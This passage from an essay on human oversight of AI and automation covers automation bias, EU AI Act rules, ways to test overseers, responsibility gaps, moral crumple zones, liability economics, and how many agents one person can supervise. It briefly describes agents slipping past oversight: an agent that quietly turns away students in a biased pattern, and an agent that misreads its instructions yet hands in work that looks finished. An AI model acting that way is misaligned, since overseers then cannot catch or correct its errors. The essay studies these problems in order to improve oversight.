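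Green then argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice, and do not reliably improve when given explanations. In an earlier experiment, he and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The participants were poor at judging how accurate the score and their own predictions were. The score also raised their estimates more when the defendant was Black.

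Much of the evidence from aviation and software supports Green's view. For instance, only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. But in the 1993 experiment with engine gauges, people caught more than twice as many of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability varied as when it was constant. This suggests that performance depends heavily on working conditions, some of which an employer or a regulator can change. The evidence is stronger for Green's claim about oversight as organisations usually arrange it than for a claim that people cannot oversee automation at all.

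He then argues that ineffective oversight makes flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Utah's officials, for example, defended the prescription pilot by pointing to its reviewing doctors. Those reviews were useful, because the doctors did not approve every renewal as it stood. The reassurance misleads people only if the reviewers miss the errors, so this claim depends on his previous one. It is also harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have abandoned without being able to promise human review.

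Green concludes that the burden of proof should move to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. A private bank's credit software would not go to a public vote, but a regulator could demand the same evidence. The Article 27 assessment would be a natural place for it.

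### Making oversight effective, and testing it

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, shares Green's doubts about overseers but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he observes that democracies also expect the people in charge to fail sometimes, and guard against it by making them give reasons, limiting their terms and having groups make decisions. A bank could apply this by rotating its loan officers and having a colleague recheck some of their files. Laux also finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

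*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which he wrote with Hannah Ruschemeier, another legal scholar, criticises Article 14's treatment of automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on the software's design and on conditions at the deployer, such as how rushed the staff are. A warning on the loan officer's screen would do little to reduce her workload. Participants in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment often followed wrong advice even though they knew that the instruments contradicting it were correct.

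*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, sets out four conditions for an effective overseer. She must have the power to change the outcome, have adequate information about the system and the case, be in a fit state to act on her own judgement, and want to do the job properly. A bank can check each condition separately. For example, a loan officer who is paid for every file she closes may have the power and information to stop a bad decision but little reason to look for one.

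In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) suggest measuring human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Suppose a bank gives two officers the same 100 applications, and the system's recommendation is wrong for 20 of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
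| Correct recommendations rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.81 | 1.28 |

Sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of wrong recommendations an officer rejects, *F* is the share of correct ones she rejects, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. An officer who cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones scores zero. Officer B catches more errors than Officer A, largely because she rejects so many recommendations, but A is better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. A test scored only on errors caught would favour B, and would give full marks to someone who rejected everything.

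But one short test is not enough to certify an officer. If she catches 14 of 20 errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. She will probably also miss a larger share of errors on the job, where they are rarer.

Such tests are a good answer to the general claim that people cannot oversee AI, because they measure how well particular people do a particular job. They do not resolve Green's worry about legitimacy, because a bank whose officers fail could keep the results private and continue to advertise its human review. That would be harder if the law required the bank to report the results and to restrict the software when its overseers could not catch enough errors.

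For software agents, some defenders of oversight concede much of Green's case. Baum and colleagues call reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what a system does, "empirically fragile" even when there are clear moments to intervene. They say that setting an agent's rules beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards is arguably compatible with Article 14. But they also discuss the danger that this approach gives people an illusion of control. A bank using it would need evidence that its rules worked, just as it needs evidence about its reviewers.

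### What nobody has specified yet

The AI Act sets no pass mark for overseers, no minimum time per case, no interval for retesting and no limit on how many agents one person may supervise. The two Singapore documents leave such figures to the organisations that use agents. Aviation rules, by contrast, name specific manoeuvres that airline pilots must practise.

Standards bodies have begun work that could fill part of this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to identify what competence people need and ensure that they have it, but it sets no test or score. ISO and IEC have also been drafting guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have been preparing a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, to support the AI Act.

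The European standard could have the greatest legal effect. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that a system which follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies to the design requirements, including Article 14, but not to the bank's duties under Article 26. Even if the provider had a detailed standard for the screen, the bank would still have to decide for itself whether the officer using it was competent.

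A limit on the number of agents per person would be hard to write, because the workload depends on how often the agents refer cases. If each agent refers *r* cases an hour and each case takes *t* minutes, one person can handle at most 60 / (*r* × *t*) agents. At two referrals an hour and six minutes per case, the maximum is five agents. If the bank changes the settings so that each agent refers one case every two hours, the same person can apparently supervise 20, although the agents make as many mistakes as before. A cap on agents would therefore protect loan applicants only if another rule determined which cases the agents had to refer.

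## Who should answer: the arguments and their incentives

Even a well-tested overseer will miss some of an agent's errors, and requiring her to be competent does not settle who should answer for them. It could be the overseer, the person who set the agent's limits, the company that deployed it or the company that built it. Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be made to answer for certain harms.

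### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for what happens when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
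3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise such a machine either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
5. Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all five are true, there will be more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias imagined a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall on average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

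Matthias accepted that there have always been some losses for which no one is responsible. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society bears the loss. He worried that such cases would become too common for either morality or liability law to ignore.

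The first step is the weakest, because people can control a risk without controlling each outcome. The refund shop's manager cannot predict which payment will be wrong, but she can find out that about 1% will be, and she decides how large a payment the software may make. Matthias dismissed such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But a driver who speeds past a school is responsible if he hits a child, even though he didn't know which child would step into the road.

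One of Matthias's own examples has the same problem. The designers of a program that looks for lung cancer had made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But somebody chose that balance between missed cancers and false alarms, and could explain the choice to a patient who had a false alarm. *Find the Gap* objects more broadly that people often lack full knowledge and control of their own actions, so if that were enough to remove responsibility, they could hardly hold one another responsible for anything.

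Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible for it and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not the kind of thing it makes sense to blame, then no responsible party is missing and it is a mistake to demand one.

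Matthias could accept most of this, since he also thinks that some harms are nobody's responsibility. He and Tigard disagree mainly about whether that is a problem. Tigard's view seems right for the vehicle on Mars. It is less convincing for a misdiagnosed patient, who may want an explanation, money for her treatment and some assurance that it won't happen to the next patient. She has reason to want these things whether or not anyone deserves blame.

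Tigard also suggested that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines. The philosopher Christian List has since compared certain AI systems to group agents, such as companies, which people already hold responsible. But a company, unlike a program, has money to pay a claim and managers who can change how it works.

*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, but objects that he doesn't explain what justifies them. It justifies them by arguing that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* similarly says that blame and praise are very often attempts to understand others and improve the future. On this view, who should answer depends partly on what they would do differently as a result.

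Matthias has moved towards a different concern. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he argued that society can close the gap only by taking on the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His complaint there is that responsible parties escape the consequences, which can happen even where there is no gap in his original sense.

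### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a person who absorbs the blame protects the technology, or at least its reputation.

Her argument starts from the fact that many people share control of a complex system, including designers, managers, regulators and operators. The operator is closest to the accident but often has limited information and few options. Afterwards, officials and journalists look for "human error", by which they generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's. The operator's share of the blame is therefore larger than their share of the control.

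Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. The accident was set off by the repair of a clogged pipe. The managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

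Elish found a reason for this in how aviation regulators certify autopilots. They treat an autopilot as software that works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a crash results from how the pilot and the autopilot interact, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

The person blamed may not even work with the system. Other drivers ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars surprisingly often. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than those drivers expected. If so, the drivers were blamed for collisions that the cars' caution had also helped to cause.

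#### What would count against the idea

Elish offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the mid-1980s. When a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting it had not, so technicians repeated the dose. A newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

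She gives two reasons for the difference. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already established that the manufacturer was at fault. The technicians could also learn of the malfunction only from patients who complained of pain. Both reasons are plausible, but she arrived at them after seeing who was blamed, and if every accident that doesn't fit the idea gets its own explanation, no accident can count as evidence against it.

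To test Elish's idea fairly, researchers would compile a list of accidents without looking at who took the blame. They would then measure separately how much each operator could have done to prevent the accident. For example, they could put other trained operators in the same situation in a simulator and count how many prevented it. If operators took most of the blame only for accidents that most of their colleagues would have prevented, blame would match control, and Elish's idea would be wrong as a general claim. The idea would gain support if operators took most of the blame even for accidents that hardly any colleague would have prevented.

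Without such a test, the evidence is mixed. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, but investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so the driver deserved some of the blame. American news reports about Air France 447 concentrated on the pilots in 2012, but a French court held the two companies solely responsible in 2026. This suggests that blame can shift after a long investigation. It doesn't refute Elish, who writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident.

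### Answering for limits set in advance

Matthias assumed that control means being able to predict or steer what a machine does. In 2018 the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a different standard, meaningful human control. As Baum and colleagues summarise it, a system must meet two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour changes when the relevant reasons of the relevant people change.
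- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

Under this standard, a manager can have meaningful control over refund software without approving individual payments, while a clerk who approves every payment without reading it may not.

The tracking condition needs an account of which reasons matter. Later work distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as a reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could respond to every reason to brake or give way and still fail to follow the driver's plan for the trip.

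Baum and colleagues describe a research-group leader whose agent answers her messages and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of the people the agent turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal. To prevent it, she would have to tell the agent beforehand that supervising students is important, and later review its refusals together.

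Their case for holding the leader responsible starts from her role as a supervisor. She has a duty to guard against certain harms to her students, much as a driver has a duty to guard against collisions. Once she delegates her correspondence to an agent, she carries out that duty by setting its limits, inspecting what it has done and revising those limits. A student who misses out on supervision can therefore ask whether the limits were adequate, even though the leader never saw the refusal and could not have predicted it.

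They call this strict moral answerability. Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people whose interests the duty protects. This differs from being blameworthy. She may be able to justify what the agent did, or admit a fault but offer a good excuse, such as ignorance she could not reasonably have avoided. If she can do neither, blame may be appropriate. Her answerability is strict because she owes the explanation even if she did everything her role required.

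The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that a person who had no chance to respond at the moment of an unforeseeable harm still had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. This reply works well when the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person in an unexpected way, since the leader knew that leaks were possible. It is harder to apply to a type of harm that nobody had thought of.

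Strict answerability would close Matthias's gap in one respect, because somebody would always have to explain a harm that the role was meant to prevent. If the software ignored limits that the leader had set properly, the supplier would have to answer for that. The leader and the supplier can both owe a full explanation for the same harm, because one's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. But a victim should be compensated for a loss only once, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay.

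They also disagree with Matthias's assumption that society cannot do without these machines. If nobody can properly oversee an agent in high-risk work, they argue, people should wait before deploying it. They think the record so far suggests that current agents do not meet the conditions.

The account is weaker when the person who sets the limits is an employee. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies may restrict what she can write. A company could put her in charge of an agent, dictate its settings, and blame her when it fails. She would have only formal authority over the limits, and strict answerability would make her the moral crumple zone. The account covers a single person who supervises agents, and Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover an institution. Since most deployers are organisations, a sensible extension would place the duty to answer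 on whoever has the power to change the limits.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

In the economic argument, the purpose of liability is to prevent future losses rather than to assign blame, so a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Someone who has to pay for losses will take the precautions that cost less than the losses they would prevent.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. Each year the agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that costs a client $100,000, so the average annual loss is $2,000. The firm can spend $300 to limit the agent's access to the accounts it needs, which cuts the risk to 0.2%. The employee who oversees the agent could instead spend $300 worth of her own time and effort watching it more closely, but this would cut the risk only to 1.7%.

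| | Cost of precaution | Average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything more | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The overseer pays closer attention | $300 | $1,700 | $2,000 |
| The firm narrows the agent's access | $300 | $200 | $500 |

If the firm bears the loss, it will spend $300 to save $1,800. If the whole loss falls on the overseer, the firm has no financial reason to narrow the access. The overseer can spend $300 to save $300, which gains her nothing. The risk therefore stays at 1.7% or 2%, and the total cost is $1,500 a year higher than necessary.

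She also cannot pay $100,000. If the most she can lose, counting her job and her savings, is $10,000, the client bears the other $90,000 of the loss, and closer attention saves her only 0.3% of $10,000, or $30 on average. Harsher blame might frighten her into trying harder, but it would not make her checks more effective.

A client could often claim compensation from the firm for its employee's carelessness. The firm would then have an incentive to prevent such mistakes, but it might wrongly conclude that the overseer was at fault. It may then discipline or replace her and leave the agent's access unchanged. Amazon called its December outage "user error", but it also introduced peer review for access to live systems, which does more to prevent another outage than blaming the user.

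Narrowing the access reduces the average loss by $1,800, so spending $300 on it makes sense for the firm if it expects to pay more than a sixth of any loss. A jury that put a third of the fault on the firm, as the Miami jury did with Tesla, would give it enough reason. But if only one client in ten discovers the mistake and claims, the precaution saves the firm $180, which is less than it costs, so the firm will not take it.

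#### When somebody else is the cheapest avoider

With other figures, the loss should fall on someone else. If the software company could ship every copy of the agent with narrow access for $20 per customer, it would be the cheapest avoider. Sometimes the overseer is the cheapest avoider. A safety driver can easily put away her phone, but staying alert through hours of uneventful driving is much harder, and her employer can do more about that.

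A court reviewing an accident may not know what each precaution would have cost. This matters most if the firm is liable only when it was careless, because the client then has to show that the firm overlooked a reasonable precaution, such as narrowing the access. If the firm is liable regardless of fault, it has a reason to look for cheap precautions that no court would have thought of. It also pays for the average loss of $200 that remains after it has taken reasonable care, which the client would otherwise bear. But clients may then take less care themselves, for example by not checking their statements.

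#### Whether contracts would correct a mistake

If the law puts a loss on the wrong party, the overseer and the firm could in principle correct this through their contract. Suppose she could pay $100,000 and the law made her do so. She would want $2,000 a year in extra pay to take the job, but only $200 if the firm narrowed the agent's access. The firm would therefore spend $300 to narrow the access and save $1,800 in pay, as it would if it were liable itself. If employees and employers usually bargained like this, it would matter little which of them the law held liable.

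For this to happen, she would have to know that the risk is 2%, and the risk depends on settings that the firm controls and she may never see. She would also need to check that the firm had narrowed the access as it promised. An applicant who asked for $2,000 more might lose the job to someone who hadn't thought about the risk.

The bargain can fail even if both sides know everything. If she can lose at most $10,000, she will want only $200 in extra pay. Narrowing the access would reduce that to $20, but the firm would spend $300 to save $180, so it leaves the access wide. This happens because most of the loss falls on the client, who is not part of the bargain. A client could at least demand better terms from the firm, but a pedestrian hit by a company's car has no contract with the company.

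Contracts are more likely to assign a loss to the right party when both sides are companies that understand the risk and can insure against it. The maker of the eye-screening software IDx-DR, for instance, accepted liability for the software's diagnoses, which clinics cannot easily check. But a supplier with more bargaining power or better information can use a contract to avoid paying for a loss it could have prevented. Doctronic's original terms limited most patients' claims to $200, although the company could do far more than a patient to find a fault in its prescribing software.

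## Oversight jobs and how to train people for them

A company that has to pay for its agents' mistakes has a financial reason to employ people who can prevent them. But "overseer" covers several jobs, and someone who is good at one may be poor at another.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends naming the people who define an agent's role, grant its authority, accept its risks, supervise its most consequential actions and approve changes to it. The company would record their names and the agent's limits in a written authorisation. Each use of an agent would need its own authorisation, since an agent that can safely draft refund letters may not be able to send payments safely. The guide draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, so it is not evidence that companies organised this way have fewer failures.

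The work falls into roughly five jobs. The tests in the last column are also suggestions, and only planted errors have a long record of use.

| Job | What the person must know | Authority needed | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's limits | The purpose of the work, its odd cases, and what the agent can reach | To refuse or withdraw the agent's access | Write limits, then run old cases through them, including strange ones |
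| Watch it run | What normal activity looks like and how the agent tends to fail | To stop it without asking anyone | An unannounced simulated failure, with a clock running |
| Review samples | The work itself, well enough to reach her own answer | To see the original evidence and reopen a case | Planted errors among ordinary cases |
| Handle escalated cases | The hard cases and the exceptions to the rules | To reject the agent's recommendation | Hard cases decided without seeing that recommendation |
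| Investigate failures | How to read the agent's logs and settings | To get records from every team and the supplier | An old failure whose cause is known |

Whoever sets the limits has to write down what experienced people usually leave unsaid. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, for a gap in rank or experience wide enough to hinder communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give vague instructions, or the junior one may see a problem and keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents can have similar problems, because a model trained to follow instructions may not challenge them. In the refund shop, a new clerk would probably ask what to do about a broken wedding present, whereas the software might pay the wrong person without asking.

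A watcher needs clear instructions on when to use her authority, and Knight Capital's staff did not have them. The World Economic Forum also wants time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed. A watcher who has an hour to respond to an alert offers little protection against an agent that can send a thousand emails in a minute.

In a small firm, one person may do all five jobs. The most awkward combination is setting the limits and investigating failures, because the investigator may have to conclude that her own rule was wrong.

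### Training people on failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people supervise an automated aid better if they have seen it fail. In 2008 they trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, it did fail during training, missing two faults out of ten.

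In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault without warning. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% also overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. A company that only shows its overseers a slide about automation bias should therefore not expect much improvement. Students without failure training did learn quickly from experience, though. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, only 22% of them overlooked it.

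At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had trained with missed alarms did no better than the rest. They had learned to look for faults when the alarm was silent, but not to doubt the aid's diagnosis when the alarm sounded.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a similar simulation to study practice with wrong diagnoses. The aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The early failure also affected the students' checking for longer than it affected their trust in the aid. Their trust recovered after about twenty correct diagnoses, but they went on checking nearly all the readings they needed.

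Checking the readings did not always prevent mistakes. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Similarly, a company's logs may show that a reviewer opened every document in a file, but not whether she took in the contents.

These sessions lasted hours, whereas an overseer may do the job for years. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review published in 2010, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both beginners and experts have it. The experiments fit that conclusion, since practice made the students' mistakes rarer but did not eliminate them. They also suggest that a refund clerk should practise on each way the software can fail, such as missing a fraudulent claim or making a wrong suggestion about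 a genuine one.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports continue to test their security screeners after training. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of some passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. Airports do this to about 1–4% of bags (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the inserted image disappears and she inspects the bag again. Under European Union rules, a screener who detects too few of the fictional threats must have more training.

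The technique has two purposes. It counteracts people's tendency to miss rare targets, and it measures how many threats each screener finds.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how well threat image projection measures screeners' performance in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. If the images were hard enough, about 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. Scores also predicted who would find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through the checkpoint.

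A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for a first impression. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If a screener's score has a reliability of 0.7 after 100 threats, its reliability rises to 0.82 after 200 and 0.90 after 400. Suppose the refund shop's manager plants errors in 2% of the 160 refunds that a clerk can properly check in a day. If the figures for screeners carried over, she would have a first impression of the clerk after about six weeks, but she could not fairly base a dismissal on the score until about six months had passed.

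Fictional threats do not always resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the machine projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for a bag. Screeners may then learn to spot signs of a fake instead of threats. A manager who plants fake refund claims could create the same problem by reusing one customer's name or one photograph of a lamp.

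When the machine adds fake threats to images of real bags, it records only how many the screener finds, not how often she stops a harmless bag, so someone who suspects every bag will score well. None of these studies compared detection of real threats at airports with and without the technique, so they better support using it to measure screeners' performance than to keep them alert.

### Working without the system

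Bainbridge and aviation regulators both recommended regular unaided work to preserve skill, but there is little direct evidence about how much practice people need.

An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggests that people may not have to give up the aid entirely. Its 56 students managed faults by hand at the beginning and again at the end. In between, some had an aid that only diagnosed faults or recommended actions, and they improved as much as students who had worked by hand throughout. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs got better at diagnosing faults, but they did not improve in the same way at stabilising the system, which they had stopped doing themselves.

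The Polish colonoscopy study is less encouraging, because its doctors kept doing many examinations without AI and their detection rate still fell. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to doubt that the software caused the drop, but if it did, frequent unaided work did not prevent it.

Unaided practice also does not teach people to catch a machine's mistakes. A clerk who settles claims by herself every Friday may stay good at it and still approve the machine's wrong suggestion on Monday without reading it.

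### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots call the largest number of robots that one person can keep working the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, called the neglect time *N*, and how long the person needs to attend to it, called the interaction time *I*:

fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works for 12 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 3 minutes. The fan-out is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. While one robot runs for 12 minutes, the operator has time to help four others for 3 minutes each, and then the first needs her again.

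Five robots is the most she could manage if everything went to schedule. She would never have a free minute, and if two robots needed help at once, one would have to wait. She also needs time to remember what each robot was doing. If that adds a minute to every interaction, the fan-out falls to 12 / 4 + 1 = 4.

The formula works less well for software agents, because their neglect time is hard to observe. A supervisor can see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may keep working and produce a report that looks finished, so she cannot tell when it first needed her to step in.

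The interaction time can also grow with the neglect time. If a coding agent works for an hour and its output takes 20 minutes to review, the fan-out is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4. If a better agent works for two hours but its output takes 40 minutes to review, the fan-out is still 4. Letting agents run longer therefore doesn't raise the fan-out unless people can review the work faster or safely review less of it.

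Agents also tend to fail together. The World Economic Forum points out that many of a company's agents may use the same underlying model, so a single weakness can affect all of them at once. A supervisor who can easily help one agent every few minutes may then have twenty that need her immediately.

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of span of control, the number of subordinates a manager can direct effectively, to the oversight of agents. They ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They don't give a number, but they expect it to depend on the task and on how serious mistakes are. A company could look for its own limit by giving a supervisor more agents until she starts to catch a smaller share of planted errors.

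### Proposals for supporting overseers, and the case for automated checks

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes both to the agents and to the organisations that use them. They divide these into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own answer before she sees the agent's, or says what evidence would change her mind |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about actions that need judgement, and presents related changes together |
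| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants errors, and watches for reviews that get faster while approvals stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Overseers do the underlying work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is failing |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving, and have no target for volume |

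The ideas are things to try, and most come from research on other kinds of automation. A few are new, including a check on whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor gets tired.

Some of these methods have drawbacks. A reviewer who must reach her own answer before seeing the agent's repeats much of its work, so a company would probably require this only for important decisions and a sample of the rest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will start to work towards whatever the company measures. Users may also dislike features that make them rely less on AI.

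The evidence for fixed breaks is mixed. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images before a break or another task. Buser found that screeners in a laboratory kept up their performance for an hour with or without breaks. In a four-month study at an airport, screeners detected fewer threats as a session went on only when they had to inspect many images per minute. For people who supervise agents, the number of decisions per hour may therefore matter more than the length of the shift.

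A more basic objection is that better automated checks will make most of this unnecessary. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers trained to refuse twice as many would still have done far worse than the automated check, and the training would have slowed everyone down.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They want to automate checks that do not require judgement, and they consider better tools necessary. But they reply that explanations can make people trust an agent too much, and that no interface can relieve a reviewer's fatigue or make up for a lack of training and expertise. They also doubt that agents will become reliable enough to need no oversight, because an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes get things wrong.

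The objection is convincing for individual commands, where a company should rely mainly on the automated check and prompt people less often. It is weaker for the other jobs. Anthropic's check was sometimes wrong about what the user had consented to, and only a person can settle what the user wanted. Someone must also decide what the check should block, measure how much it misses, and investigate failures. Better checks would therefore reduce the number of people watching agents, but those who remain would need more expertise.

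### Where the next overseers will come from

People have usually learned to judge difficult cases by doing simpler work first. A refund clerk starts with claims for broken lamps, and after a few years she can judge a disputed claim for a piano. If software handles all the lamp claims, the shop will still need someone to judge the piano claims but will have no simpler job in which to train that person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the basic skills they would need to take over from it.

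The economist Enrique Ide modelled this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). In his model, young workers work alongside experts early in their careers and pick up practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Automating beginners' tasks raises output immediately, but the next generation of experts knows less, and growth slows. Firms automate more of these tasks than would be best for society because they get the savings now and do not bear all the losses from reduced learning. Ide roughly estimates that this could reduce long-run American growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. The result depends on the assumption that people learn mainly by doing the work. Ide also finds that AI assistants can partly make up for lost experience, though they may give beginners less reason to gain experience themselves.

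A company may underinvest in training even if it knows it will need experts. Suppose it costs $40,000 more to have a beginner do a year's work than to have an agent do it. Once trained, she brings her employer $25,000 a year more than her pay for four years, or $100,000 in total, so training her is clearly worthwhile. But if there is a 70% chance that a competitor hires her as soon as she is trained, the company can expect only $30,000 of that benefit, so it uses the agent. If every company reasons this way, there will be no trained people to hire.

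Rent and minimum wage laws limit how far a beginner can solve this by accepting lower pay while she learns, even though she will keep the skill. She also cannot be sure that the job she is training for will exist in five years.

Employment figures give some reason for concern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to that of older workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The rise in interest rates in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, could also explain this, as could technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, which makes a general downturn a less likely cause. But a firm that has hired too many programmers will often stop recruiting before it dismisses experienced ones, which would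 also reduce the number of young programmers. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the figures count jobs and do not show whether the people who still have them are learning less.

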